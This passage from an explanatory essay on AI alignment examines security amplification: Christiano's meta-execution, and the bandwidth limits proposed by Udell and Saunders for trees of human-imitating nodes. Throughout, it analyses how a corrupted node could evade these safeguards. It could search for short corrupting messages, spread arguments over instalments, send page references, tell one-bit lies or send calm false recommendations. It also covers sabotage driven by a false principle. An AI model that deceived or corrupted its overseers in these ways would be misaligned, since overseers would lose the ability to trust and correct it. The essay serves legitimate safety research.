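It could also be much smaller, because the condition has to hold for every sub-question, not just on average. If a node with 16 helpers copies its whole question into a sub-question and adds a few words, that sub-question discards nothing and may be up to 5 bits more complex than the original. An attacker needs only one such path through the tree. In the transit example, "What did comparable tunnels cost?" could have come from hundreds of cities, but a node asking whether a particular plan is fair to a particular neighbourhood may have to describe both in detail.

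Some families of questions might also lead mainly to more questions in the same family. Christiano thinks a better analysis would have to rule this out, and suggests a condition from graph theory. If each question is linked to its sub-questions, the resulting network should be a "small set expander", meaning that most links from any small set of questions lead out of that set. A small family that mainly produced more of its own questions would violate this condition. It would also be very close to what Steiner calls an attractor, so both seem to be worried about the same structure.

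Christiano wrote that "there's no way" his definition is the right one and that he expected people to find a better one. The derivation is therefore best read as an argument that splitting questions could make them safer, under conditions that nobody has shown to hold for real questions.

### Splitting a question nobody has read

Somebody has to split the original question, and a person who reads all 100 bits of it to do so has already been exposed to any attack it contains. Christiano's meta-execution gets around this by answering a question through many small steps, so that no node has to see the whole question.

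Every message in meta-execution consists of some text and some pointers. A node might see "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]", where the colours stand for other messages that it hasn't opened. It can do four things:

- open a pointer and read the text behind it, which may contain further pointers
- create a fresh copy of the exemplar
- send a copy a message, which can include unopened pointers, and read the reply
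- reply to its own parent, which ends its work

Suppose the documents for the transit question include the sentence "The tunnel floods in spring." In a discussion of his proposal, Christiano suggested working out what a sentence means by dividing it in two in every possible way, asking about each part, and then asking which combination of meanings is most plausible. For this sentence, the process might go like this:

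1. A node receives the question "What does the sentence with the list of words [A] mean?" and leaves [A] unopened.
2. The list has five words, so there are four places to cut it. For each cut, the node asks one helper about the first part and another about the second.
3. The helpers make further cuts until each piece is a single word. A node that opens "spring" doesn't know the rest of the sentence, so it replies with pointers to several meanings, including a season, a metal coil and a place where water comes out of the ground.
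4. Another node receives the question "Which of [D], [E] and [F] could be the time when something happens?" and picks the season.
5. The first node gets back a message such as "the claim that [G] does [H] during [I]". It can pass this to whoever is estimating maintenance costs.

Nobody has read the sentence, but the group can now use what it says. This takes a great deal of work. If every helper tries every cut, the five-word sentence leads to 81 questions about the meaning of a phrase, and a twenty-word sentence leads to more than a billion. Most of these are repeats, so storing the answers reduces the totals to 15 and 210, not counting the questions about how to combine the parts. Repeated rounds of training also help, because nodes in one round can split a page into sentences and let a model from an earlier round split the sentences.

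Two features of the design limit the damage if something goes wrong. First, messages and copies never change. When a node asks a copy a question, the system keeps the original copy and creates a second version that remembers the exchange, so a harmful message affects only the versions that have read it. Second, each copy has a budget. The first copy might start with a billion operations, and every message it opens or sends uses one. Its helpers' budgets come out of what it has left, so a corrupted node and its helpers can't use more operations than the node's parent gave it.

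What a node reads now depends on both the original question and how other nodes have processed it, and someone who writes a harmful question controls only the question. Those other nodes try to avoid creating anything they couldn't handle themselves, and Christiano hopes that overcoming their efforts would take an attacker a lot of extra work. To see whether this is plausible, he considered three weaknesses that a person might have.

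### A magic phrase

Suppose a node fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". Christiano also assumes that merely thinking of the phrase has the same effect. Revealing the text one letter at a time wouldn't help, because at "not playing so" the node might guess the rest. The group can't filter out the phrase either, because it has to be safe against weaknesses it doesn't know about, including ones a cleverer attacker has found.

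Meta-execution gives some protection here. If the phrase appears in the input, each word goes to a different node. The nodes above them receive something like "the claim that [x] has property [y]", where [y] leads to "does not have property [z]" and [z] leads to "is currently doing [w]". The group can work out that somebody isn't playing a card game without any node putting the three words together.

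But nodes also write new messages, and one of these might contain the phrase by accident. Christiano suggests that nodes vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't predict what they will write. For example, if writing the phrase depends on four choices, each with eight equally good options, a node will write it about once in 4,096 attempts even if the attacker has arranged everything else. Voting can reduce the risk further, because three copies that choose their words independently will seldom all write the phrase. It may still appear somewhere in a large tree, but the attacker can't count on that being a place where it matters.

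None of this works if the phrase that makes a node fail is a common one. If a node fails whenever it reads "one more", Christiano would give up, because a person who fails that easily isn't secure enough to start with.

### An argument that is too convincing

Splitting up the words of an argument doesn't protect the group from it, because the group has to judge the argument at some point. Christiano imagines a person who judges human arguments fairly well, so that hearing one usually makes their beliefs more accurate. A much more intelligent author might write arguments that convince this person whether or not the conclusions are true, and in the extreme case could convince them of almost anything.

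To deal with this, the group would have to judge arguments without any one node reading them in full. A node might receive the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and break it down further. Another node would see only a summary of the steps and their verdicts. If a consultant's report argues that the city should scrap its buses, for instance, no node would read the whole report and be exposed to its full persuasive effect.

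Christiano also offers a test for whether an argument convinces people for bad reasons. If you learn that you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, and end up believing its conclusion, you might as well believe the conclusion now. So if a full description of how you will evaluate an argument does not persuade you that you ought to be convinced, something must be wrong with your evaluation.

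An argument may convince the group, and the summary of the evaluation may look sound, even though the conclusion is unjustified. The mistake may be hidden inside one of the steps, in which case further rounds of splitting might expose it, or the summary itself may be misleading. Somebody could then summarise how the group evaluated the summary and check the new summary, but that might be misleading too.

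An argument that remained convincing at every level would be a fixed point: another round of the procedure would leave its effect unchanged. Security amplification could then never make attacking the group harder than finding that argument. In the numerical example above, the threshold started at 27 bits and rose by 3 bits per round. If the simplest fixed point has 60 bits, the threshold stops rising after 11 rounds.

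Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of such an argument. He also wasn't sure that one would count as an attack, because someone who still accepts it after examining their reasoning at every level seems to be convinced for reasons they endorse. He thought it much more likely that meta-execution wouldn't be able to evaluate arguments at all, and that nodes would have to go back to reading them directly.

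Splitting can't remove an error that the exemplar would make again at every level, and a false principle that they sincerely hold might cause such an error. Suppose the exemplar believes that a big enough disaster justifies any precaution, however unlikely the disaster is. A message claims that the transit project has a tiny chance of causing an enormous catastrophe, and a node decides to sabotage it. The summary would read "[the action] is right because [the stakes] are large enough", and each later copy would approve it on the same principle. By Christiano's test, the exemplar may have been convinced for reasons they endorse, but the node would still be sabotaging the city's project.

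Someone who knew exactly how to reason about such matters could write a safe procedure for the nodes to follow. A commenter in another discussion of Christiano's approach described this as a detailed design for meta-execution with evidence that it works. The commenter wasn't optimistic, because natural language is imprecise and people have many unknown security holes, so it is hard to see what could justify confidence in the instructions.

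### A broken intuition

Some judgments can't be broken down because people don't know how they make them. Christiano supposes that some questions take only twenty seconds to ask, and that a person can answer them intuitively but can't elaborate. Most of these answers may be right, but a few could be badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could then try to make the group's decision depend on that answer.

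Christiano suggests changing what happens around the intuition:

- Ask many copies about randomly varied versions of the case, in case the problem lies in one particular wording.
- Have other nodes examine a description of the case for reasons to distrust people's reactions to it.
- Collect reactions to a range of similar cases and draw conclusions from the whole pattern.
- Treat the reaction as evidence. If a thought experiment convinces a node that some action is extraordinarily important, the group has learned something about the action, but it doesn't have to obey.

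These precautions look effective against an intuition that fails only under unusual conditions. But if every version of the case produces the same reaction, the group will conclude that the reaction is sound. Christiano thinks it is then unclear what grounds anyone would have for calling the reaction a vulnerability, though this doesn't completely reassure him.

They also assume that the panicking node reports its reaction honestly. A node that replies "this frightened me, and I now think we should cancel the project" has given the group useful evidence. But if the fright has turned the node against its task, it may instead send a calm and plausible recommendation, and the others won't know there is a reaction to discount. Asking many copies about varied versions of the question would help only if most of the copies stayed cooperative.

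Christiano said he had no convincing argument that meta-execution would fix any of the three weaknesses, but he thought people could test it by having volunteers act as the nodes. Researchers could check whether volunteers who see an argument only in pieces judge it at least as well as those who read all of it. They could also pick a simple idea and test whether a group can make decisions without any member coming across that idea, even when someone writes the inputs to force it on them. Christiano had written a program that lets people try meta-execution, and his experiments with it had made him considerably more optimistic.

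### Why meta-execution can't work alone

Christiano published these three cases in October 2016. In a note he later added to the post, he wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain there what had changed his mind, so readers have to infer the reason from his other writing.

Christiano had doubts early on, and in the original post he called it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the group aligned. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, pointed to notes that Christiano had added to a different post, from March 2016, which described meta-execution as the ingredient "furthest from existing ML practice" and said that its feasibility was not obvious. Dai took this to mean that the approach had come to look harder to Christiano over the course of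 that year. These doubts fall well short of a claim that meta-execution can't work.

The closest thing to an explanation is in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), where Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He named some obstacles that might defeat it completely. One was that important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely, in which case security amplification might be impossible. When a reader asked for examples of arguments that had changed his mind before, Christiano replied that an earlier comment by the same reader had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and "forced me to lower my overall goals". He believed that the scheme had survived in a slightly different form.

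Christiano most likely gave up hope of splitting everything. He had conceded elsewhere that some abilities, such as translation, are lost when divided into small steps. If a group has to keep some large pieces whole to be useful, one of those pieces can contain an attack, and the developers need another defence for them. This interpretation fits both the note and the reply, but he didn't say so explicitly in either.

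Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 for his entry, raised a different objection in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. He argued that a group can be corrupted even if none of its members is. His argument relies on meta-execution being Turing complete, which means that, with suitable nodes, it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. For example, one pointer could hold the computer's memory, and another could keep track of the current position in it.

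Although the framework is Turing complete, a particular group of nodes may not be. But Langlois pointed out that systems are often Turing complete by accident, and he suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be too. If so, an attacker could write an input that works as a program. Each node would carry out one harmless-looking step, while the group computed whatever the attacker wanted.

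He compared this to return-oriented programming, a way of breaking into computers in which the attacker makes the target run short pieces of its own code in a new order, without adding any code. The budget documents in the transit example could do something similar with cross-references. One page could contain an instruction to multiply two figures, another to look up the result in an appendix, and a third to copy out the paragraph found there. Each node would read only an instruction that might appear in any badly organised report, but together the nodes would assemble a recommendation that the attacker wrote.

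Running a program isn't harmful in itself. A person can follow a hostile program with pencil and paper without adopting its aims, and a careful group could treat the result as something the documents contain rather than as its own advice. To do that, some node has to notice that the input is controlling the process. AI safety researcher William Saunders, who contributed to Langlois's argument, pointed out that this is harder when each node sees only a fragment. He suggested that developers might have to accept that the group can run arbitrary programs and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find. Langlois concluded that if each node sees less, the group might lose as much security as its members gain.

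This is an objection to the last item on Christiano's list, that a group of corrigible members is corrigible. It means that a proof that every node reads only safe messages wouldn't be enough. Christiano described the objection as an intuition pump for why security amplification is probably harder than one might think. It doesn't prove security amplification impossible, because it doesn't show that an attacker could find a suitable program, or that a careful group would obey one.

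## Limiting what a node may read

If a tree has to keep some pieces of a question whole, a node may still read something that corrupts it. Udell would tightly limit how much information travels between nodes, so that the corrupted node can't pass the harmful text on. He credits the idea to William Saunders, but Saunders describes a different limit, which covers everything a node looks at. Both are called bandwidth limits, and an argument for one doesn't always support the other.

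### Two limits with the same name

Udell's limit applies only to the questions and replies passed between nodes, which have to be short. A node can still read whole books and run programs while it works, and some of these may corrupt it. If a 300-page manifesto corrupts a node, the node can't fit the manifesto into its reply, so its parent should stay uncorrupted.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes two kinds of overseer, its term for the person at a node. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to work on an input, and may read as much of it as time allows, along with whatever the helpers send back. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a finite input set, whether they are the original question or the helpers' replies. The overseer can still use the pointers described earlier to pass anything else to another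 copy without reading it.

In the transit example, a node under Udell's limit could read a consultant's entire report and send back a single price. Each copy of a low-bandwidth overseer could read only a small piece of the report, such as a figure or a short phrase, and other copies would combine the results.

The two limits also have to treat pointers differently. Udell's limit has to count a pointer as the whole document it points to, because otherwise a corrupted node could reply with a pointer to the manifesto. A low-bandwidth overseer can safely receive a pointer to anything, because the same limit applies when they open it.

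In the comments on Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano gave an example of work at this scale. A node is asked to "List some facts that relate humans, age, and the ocean". It replies that one such fact is [A], where [A] points to a message about young people being unable to swim in the sea. The parent doesn't read that message, but can ask another copy whether [A] matters to the problem. Christiano meant this to show that people can do useful work on inputs small enough to be safe.

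People may confuse the two pictures partly because Christiano's proposal changed. A commenter in the same discussion recalled a description they had given in March 2016, in which the person at a node has a whole day to think and writes down anything worth keeping before a reset. Christiano didn't object at the time. He published his proposal for security amplification that October, and the commenter thought even people who understood the new version still relied on intuitions from the old one.

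### Why a limit might work

The argument for limiting messages is short:

1. Any message that would corrupt the exemplar contains at least a certain amount of information.
2. The limit is below that amount.
3. So no message that fits within the limit can corrupt the node that reads it.
4. So a corrupted node can't corrupt its parent or its helpers.

If this is right, the benefit is large. In the worst case in the earlier table, the root became corrupt for 45% of questions. If corruption can't spread at all, that share falls to one in a million, because only the root's own reading can corrupt it.

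A limit in bits restricts how many different messages a sender can choose from, not how long the messages are. The limit also covers hidden signals (discussed in a later section), because two wordings of the same answer count as two messages.

No result in information theory implies that a harmful message must contain many bits, so the first premise is a guess about people. Udell invites readers to test it by recalling the shortest argument that ever changed their mind about a moral question. Most people will probably recall something longer than a sentence, but the test covers only arguments they happened to encounter. The effect of a short remark can also depend on years of earlier reading. All the nodes have the exemplar's memories, so a few words can remind any of them of a book they all know.

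Udell relies on adversarial questions being complex "in general", but a corrupted node can choose the exceptions. It doesn't have to forward the text that corrupted it. It may have read 300 pages and then thought of a six-word message that would have the same effect on its parent, which it is well placed to do because it is a copy of the person it is trying to convert. Whether a limit on reading works therefore depends on the simplest message that would corrupt the parent, rather than a typical one.

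A corrupted node could also search for such a message. Suppose it is directly below the root in the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, so that it has 111,110 helpers at all levels. If each helper spends its fifteen minutes reading candidate messages, at 30 seconds each, together they can try about 3.3 million. The helpers are copies of the root's exemplar, so they are nearly ideal test subjects. If the limit permits 100 million messages, the node can try one in thirty of them, and more if it works on several questions. The limit should therefore exclude harmful messages entirely, not just make them rare.

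### How little fits under the limit

Using Christiano's two guesses from the previous section, Saunders treats an input set of 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) as probably safe and one of 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits) as probably unsafe.

Christiano's guess is about random questions that a well-meaning person might come up with, so it may not hold for every input set. Someone hostile could fill a much smaller set with attacks. Developers would therefore have to choose the contents in an ordinary way. Christiano suggests something like this when he describes an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries, a set of about 30 bits.

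Saunders converts the two figures into more familiar units:

| Kind of message | Amount that fits within 10⁸ | Amount that fits within 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Two words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 can form 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ messages, and seven can form 10²⁸. Six pixels with 16 possible shades each can form 16⁶, or about 17 million, images, so a low-bandwidth overseer at the safe end of the range couldn't look at even a small icon, let alone a photograph.

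Udell, citing Saunders, gives Christiano's safe length as a sentence of about six common English words. Whether that is right depends on how one counts the possible messages. Six arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁴ messages, which is 10¹⁶ times the limit of 10⁸. Six freely chosen words stay below that limit only if the vocabulary has at most 21 words.

Saunders's figure for typical English, on the other hand, would allow ten words, so six are well within the limit. But that figure implies only about 2.6 bits per word, which seems too low. At that rate there would be about 63,000 typical six-word messages. Varying just the nationality and the object in "How much do Spanish tunnels cost?" gives 200,000 sensible questions, assuming 200 nationalities and 1,000 kinds of object. A low rate might suit someone guessing the next word of a long text after reading everything before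 it, but a node reads each message without any preceding text.

A word with its space takes up about six characters, so at the one bit per character assumed earlier, six words carry 36 bits, enough for about 70 billion possible messages. That is between Christiano's two figures, a range in which he isn't sure whether attacks would appear. The safe limit of 27 bits would allow only four or five words. Udell's figure therefore isn't absurd, but Christiano's guesses hardly justify calling a six-word sentence guaranteed safe.

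Udell's 280-character messages exceed the probably unsafe size at either rate. At one bit per character, each contains 280 bits, nearly three times that size. At Saunders's lower rate, each is about 47 words, more than the 38 he gives as probably unsafe. A tweet-length limit would stop a manifesto, but Christiano's guesses give no reason to think it would stop every attack.

The request about humans, age and the ocean shows how restrictive the safe limit is. If a node could receive this request for any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be about 170 billion versions of it, even ignoring word order. To fit within 10⁸, developers would have to restrict the vocabulary to about 840 words, and these requests alone would then fill the limit. An input set made up of common questions could include this one if it left out stranger combinations, such as lichens, usury and harpsichords.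 But then a node asked to relate those three would need a way to divide the task further.

### Testing every message in the set

Another advantage of the smaller figure is that people could test that many messages. Christiano imagines workers who generate and read a new question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week. One person would test about 200,000 questions a year, so ten people would test two million a year and take 50 years to reach 10⁸.

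Christiano suspects that a little selection, by looking in promising places, would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If so, 10 million well-chosen questions, or perhaps even 100,000, would be as informative as 100 million random ones. The ten people could test 10 million in 5 years and 100,000 in about 18 days. But testing 10³⁰ messages at two million a year would take 5 × 10²³ years, so even a thousandfold gain would not make it practical.

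He has in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knows about every danger anyone has thought of. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on this kind of person, and if it did, he suspects that developers could strengthen the person against it. Teams of testers could also do this work alongside ordinary data collection, since people have to answer many questions to train the model anyway.

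A random sample with no attacks in it doesn't prove that the set contains none. If three messages in 100 million were attacks, a random sample of 100 million would still have a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, with 2.2 million messages per question, about one question in 15 would involve an attack. Selective testing can also miss attacks, because it can only rule out the kinds that the testers know to look for.

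Because the input set is finite, developers can go through every input instead of sampling. They can record what the person does for each of the 10⁸ inputs and use the resulting table in place of the person. If the person's answers to the same input vary, they can record several. Saunders points out that such a lookup table would do everything a low-bandwidth overseer does. With one 100-character answer per input, the table would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, whereas a table with 10³⁰ rows would be too large for anyone to store.

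Going through the whole list would take ten people the full 50 years, and they would also have to notice that an attack had worked. Someone whose goals have changed has a reason to hide it, so other people would need to check the answers. A message might also corrupt a reader without affecting the reply that the table records. This matters less in a table than in a person, because the table only returns recorded replies, and corruption that never changes any reply can do no harm.

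A node is also supposed to read each message with no memory of earlier ones, but a human tester who reads 200,000 questions a year remembers many of them. Developers could instead test a model that imitates the exemplar and reset it after every message. At 1,000 messages a second, the model would finish all 10⁸ messages in about 28 hours. The developers would then have to check 100 million answers, and some of the failures might come from flaws in the imitation rather than from the exemplar.

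For larger input sets, one alternative is to study the model itself instead of testing it on inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, hopes to estimate how often a trained model will do something rare but unacceptable by analysing a description of its computation, such as its weights, without relying on samples of inputs and outputs. In principle, such a method could estimate failure rates far too low for any test to detect. ARC says it still needs the estimators and a way to handle realistic inputs, so developers can't yet use this approach to justify a larger input set.

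### Which dangers each version blocks

Under Saunders's definition, an input set of 10⁸ messages could mean either that each message comes from the set, however many a node reads, or that there are only 10⁸ possibilities for everything the node reads during its work. The lookup table requires the second, stricter meaning. If a person reads just two messages from the set, one after the other, there are already 10¹⁶ possible histories, and the person may respond differently to each.

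There are thus three limits to compare. The table shows which dangers each of them would block if developers set it at 27 bits.

| Danger | Limit on each message between nodes | Limit on each message a node opens | Limit on everything a node reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful text that a node finds in its own research | Not blocked | Partly blocked | Blocked |
| Directions to a harmful text | Not blocked | Partly blocked | Blocked |
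| An argument in instalments | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |
| A very short trigger | Blocked only if tests find it | Blocked only if tests find it | Blocked only if tests find it |
| A false answer | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

"Blocked" assumes that attacks need more than 27 bits, except in the row for short triggers. The entries in the middle column are partial because a node that may open any number of short messages could still read a long text one phrase at a time.

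### Directions instead of the text

A node under Udell's limit may not need to send its parent a harmful text if the parent can find the same text itself. In Udell's thought experiment, every copy works in an identical room with a library. If the library has 100,000 books of 1,000 pages each, a 27-bit message is enough to identify any one of its 10⁸ pages.

A corrupted node could therefore answer a question about tunnel costs with a price and a page reference. References are normal in research, and a careful parent might look this one up to check the price. If the page contains the argument that corrupted the node, the parent reads the whole argument, even though the node sent only a few bits.

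Computers create the same problem. If a node found a harmful text by running a program, it might be able to describe the program in a few words, and a parent with the same software could run it and get the same text. Even a short hint might lead the parent into the thinking that corrupted the node.

Developers could reduce this risk by forbidding parents to look up references or by giving each node different books. But the first would make answers harder to check, and the second would leave some nodes without the books they need. Saunders's limits address the risk more directly because they cover whatever a node reads, including the page. A low-bandwidth overseer who receives the reference can only pass it on or open a tiny part of the page.

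### Many short messages

Even if each message is limited in length, an argument can be spread over several messages, as long as the first makes the parent ask for more. A commenter on Udell's post raised this possibility for 280-character messages, and thought that changing someone's worldview this way would be difficult but not clearly implausible.

In the transit example, a corrupted node might answer the question about construction costs with "Depends who is lying." This fits within the safe limit and gives the parent a good reason to ask what it means. If each exchange takes ten seconds, the parent can have 90 in fifteen minutes. At 27 bits per reply, it could receive 2,430 bits, or about 400 words of ordinary prose, which is too short for a manifesto but enough for a full page of argument.

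This attack is harder in basic HCH because a node finishes its work when it replies, so a follow-up question goes to a fresh copy that hasn't read the harmful text. That copy will probably say honestly that it doesn't know of anyone lying. The attack continues only if the new question leads the fresh copy to the same text and the text corrupts it too, which could happen if both copies consult the same documents. In strong HCH, a node can put further questions to the same copy, so the corrupted node can continue the conversation itself.

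Instalments can also come from several helpers, so a limit on each message doesn't by itself limit how much a node reads in total. A node that reads 100 answers of 27 bits has read 2,700 bits, about as much as ten tweets. In the smaller example used throughout, a node reads one question and ten replies, a total of 297 bits. This is more than one tweet and about three times Christiano's unsafe figure.

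How much this helps an attacker depends on how many of those bits the attacker controls. If only one of ten helpers is corrupt, that helper controls just its own 27 bits, unless the parent asks it for more. Random corruption would rarely affect two helpers of the same parent, but somebody who wrote the documents behind all ten replies might influence all of them. The helpers would still choose their own words, which makes it harder to get a carefully constructed argument through to the parent. However, an attacker who knew the exemplar well might predict many of those choices.

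Limiting everything a node reads removes the need to guess the attacker's share. The limit has to cover the original question, all the replies and anything else the node opens. If the total is 27 bits and the node reads eleven messages, each message can average only about 2.5 bits, enough to choose between five or six possibilities. The same 27 bits could instead cover one of 32,768 questions (15 bits) and twelve yes-or-no answers. Even the unsafe total of 100 bits would allow only nine bits for each of the eleven messages, less than it takes to specify an arbitrary word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

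A node's own notes don't have to count towards the total it may read, at least if it always responds to the same input in the same way. Its notes are then determined by who it is and what it has read, so they don't add to the number of possible histories. But each copy has to start with no memory of previous questions. Otherwise an attacker could spread the argument over several questions, and the total would gradually exceed the limit.

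Such a small total limit would change the shape of the tree. A node couldn't compare ten detailed replies itself, so it would have to have other copies compare them two at a time, or first reduce each reply to a few possibilities. The safest version of the limit therefore makes ordinary research most difficult.

### A trigger that fits within the limit

None of the three limits blocks an attack simple enough to fit within it. The magic phrase in Christiano's example, "not playing solitaire", has three words. Specifying three arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 40 bits. A safe input set of arbitrary two-word phrases would therefore exclude the phrase, but a set of common English sentences might include it.

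A smaller set still reduces the risk from triggers that nobody knows about. Suppose one in 10¹² of the messages developers might allow would corrupt the exemplar. A set of 10⁸ messages would then have about a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a trigger, while a set of 10³⁰ would contain about 10¹⁸ triggers. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why Christiano's two guesses can differ so much.

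For the strictest limit, developers could in principle test every possible history and remove any trigger they found from the set. Testing is less conclusive for the other two, because a message that is harmless to a fresh reader may not be harmless to someone who has just read something else, and testing every short message would not cover every state of mind in which a node might read it. For example, a node under Udell's limit might have spent hours studying simulation and torture before it receives the message.

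Udell's claim about six-word sentences is weaker for nodes that are already close to changing their minds. His nodes read freely, so some will be in that position, and they may need very little more persuasion. He finds it hard to see how so few words could contain enough to endanger a thoughtful researcher, and he is probably right about someone at the start of a working day.

### Lies of one bit

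A corrupted node can still mislead its parent without corrupting it. If the parent asks whether the second design costs more to build, the node can answer "no" when the honest answer is "yes". The false answer takes only one bit, so a limit on communication can't prevent it without blocking answers entirely.

A tight limit may even make lies harder to detect. A node with plenty of room has to explain a false price, and the parent might notice a weak argument or an impossible figure. If the node may send only a few bits, it can leave out the explanation without arousing suspicion. The parent could ask more about the calculation, but the answers would count toward the parent's own reading limit.

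But the limit can stop corruption from spreading between nodes, and isolated failures are easier to defend against. In the earlier example, about 67% of top-level questions had a corrupted node somewhere in the tree. Stopping the spread doesn't change that figure, and each of those nodes can still lie. But if three copies answered each question in the tree, a simple program could pass on the majority's answer, and the parent would still read only one answer. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupt, only about one top-level question in 300,000 would have a place in its tree where two of the three copies were corrupt.

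Under Udell's limit, however, three copies working on the same question may well consult the same book, and if it contains a harmful argument, it may lead all three to lie. Low-bandwidth overseers are less exposed to this because none of them reads the argument. With such overseers, voting would mainly have to deal with occasional lapses, like Christiano's one bad day in a million.

Lies from the ten nodes directly below the root would do the most damage. But each of these nodes has only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupt through its own work, so this happens to one of them for only about one question in 100,000. If corruption can't spread, the most influential nodes are no more likely to lie than any others.

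### Who reads the answer

All three limits protect nodes, but the person who asked the question also has to read the answer. A city that wants a detailed report on its transit designs needs more than 27 bits. A low-bandwidth tree could assemble the report by combining pointers, without any node reading all of it. If someone had hidden a harmful argument in the source documents, the tree might deliver it intact to the city's officials, who would be the first to read it.

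The same danger arises if people use a less restricted tree to design a safer one. A commenter on Saunders's post suggested asking high-bandwidth overseers to work out how low-bandwidth overseers should reason, or having the high-bandwidth tree act as the overseer. This might help if ordinary people aren't clever enough to write the instructions. The high-bandwidth tree also wouldn't need to run for as long, or on as many inputs, as it would if it answered every question. And people might be able to check instructions that they couldn't have written.

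Another participant replied that a corrupted tree could hide the harmful input in the instructions and so corrupt the people who check them. Checking the tree's output by hand is therefore secure only if the tree is secure.

One answer to this was that the tree might not have to be very big. A tree of 10²⁰ high-bandwidth nodes might fail, while one of 10¹⁵ might be safe and still able to do the job. If each node had, say, a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of becoming corrupt, the smaller tree would contain a corrupted node about once in a thousand runs, and the larger one would contain about 100 in every run. But at the one-in-a-million rate used earlier, even the smaller tree would contain about a billion corrupted nodes, so the proposal needs high-bandwidth overseers who are already extraordinarily hard to corrupt.

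## What the limit costs, and checking nodes as an alternative

Low-bandwidth overseers are harder to corrupt because they read so little, but this also prevents them from using any skill that depends on seeing a lot at once, which matters more for some tasks than others. An alternative is to allow long messages and have some nodes check the others for signs of corruption.

### What a table of responses could do

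Saunders uses the lookup table described earlier as a simple test of how much a low-bandwidth tree could achieve. A table could replace the person at every node, so the tree can do only what a very large number of table lookups can do. Anyone who doubts that lookups could accomplish some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

A researcher who sees only four or five words at a time has little opportunity to be brilliant. The test is useful because people naturally imagine a brilliant researcher at every node.

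Tables can still do a lot. Children learn to multiply long numbers using a table of 100 products and a few rules for adding and carrying. A tree that followed the same rules could work out that 351 × 5,019 is 1,761,669 without any node reading either number in full. But this works because people know the procedure and can write it down, which nobody can do for many other things that people do well.

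Wei Dai proposed translation as an example. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences may understand a new sentence perfectly but be unable to explain how, so they can't divide the work into steps for other people. Suppose the documents for the transit question include "Le tunnel prend l'eau au printemps" (the tunnel lets in water in spring). A node that sees only "prend" might suggest "takes", "catches" or "sets", as concrete does. A node that could read three words together would recognise the idiom. But if a pronoun referred to something thirty words earlier, no node would see both.

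Christiano accepts that the translation will get worse. He says that after enough rounds of amplification, the system may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the system learns to use outside resources, including human translators. It would then have to decide when to trust a translator, which is a different skill from translating.

The translator would still read the whole document, so any attack in it could lead them to write a misleading or harmful translation. Christiano acknowledges a trade-off between the benefits and risks of using outside information. He hopes to keep this problem separate from the training of the system's own reasoning.

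He is more optimistic about recognising images. In a discussion that Saunders quotes, Christiano describes a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that by claiming that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. If each step halves the disputed area, the debaters need about 20 steps to get from a million pixels to one.

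Christiano had played three rounds and believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images, because a tree could follow the same claims in reverse, from pixels up to the cat. However, his debaters could see the whole picture and choose which claims to make, whereas a low-bandwidth tree would have to find those claims itself. The game also needs something simple to check at the end. For a picture, that can be a pixel, but it is less clear what could settle a dispute about the tone of a sentence.

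### Experiments with split tasks

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with simpler claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine them. At least four people judged each step without seeing the other steps. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step looked valid.

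| What the procedure used | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, simpler claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The split arguments evidently contained some useful information, but the researchers chose the thresholds for accepting a step after seeing the data. Three other settings for the deepest trees gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The results also don't show whether adding a level of simpler claims helped.

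One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer meant immature adults, and another part of the review showed that one of them had graduated from college. The evidence against the claim was spread through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a quotation of about 200. In most cases where judges accepted a false claim under one setting, they had also failed to notice that key evidence was missing, which is hard to spot when someone else has chosen everything they see.

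Early language models had the simpler problem of often getting individual steps wrong. *Factored Cognition*, a report by the open AI research group EleutherAI, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with nested expressions. Working in steps, GPT-3 got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Splitting the problems improved accuracy by a larger factor on the deeper ones, but errors still accumulated because every step had to be right.

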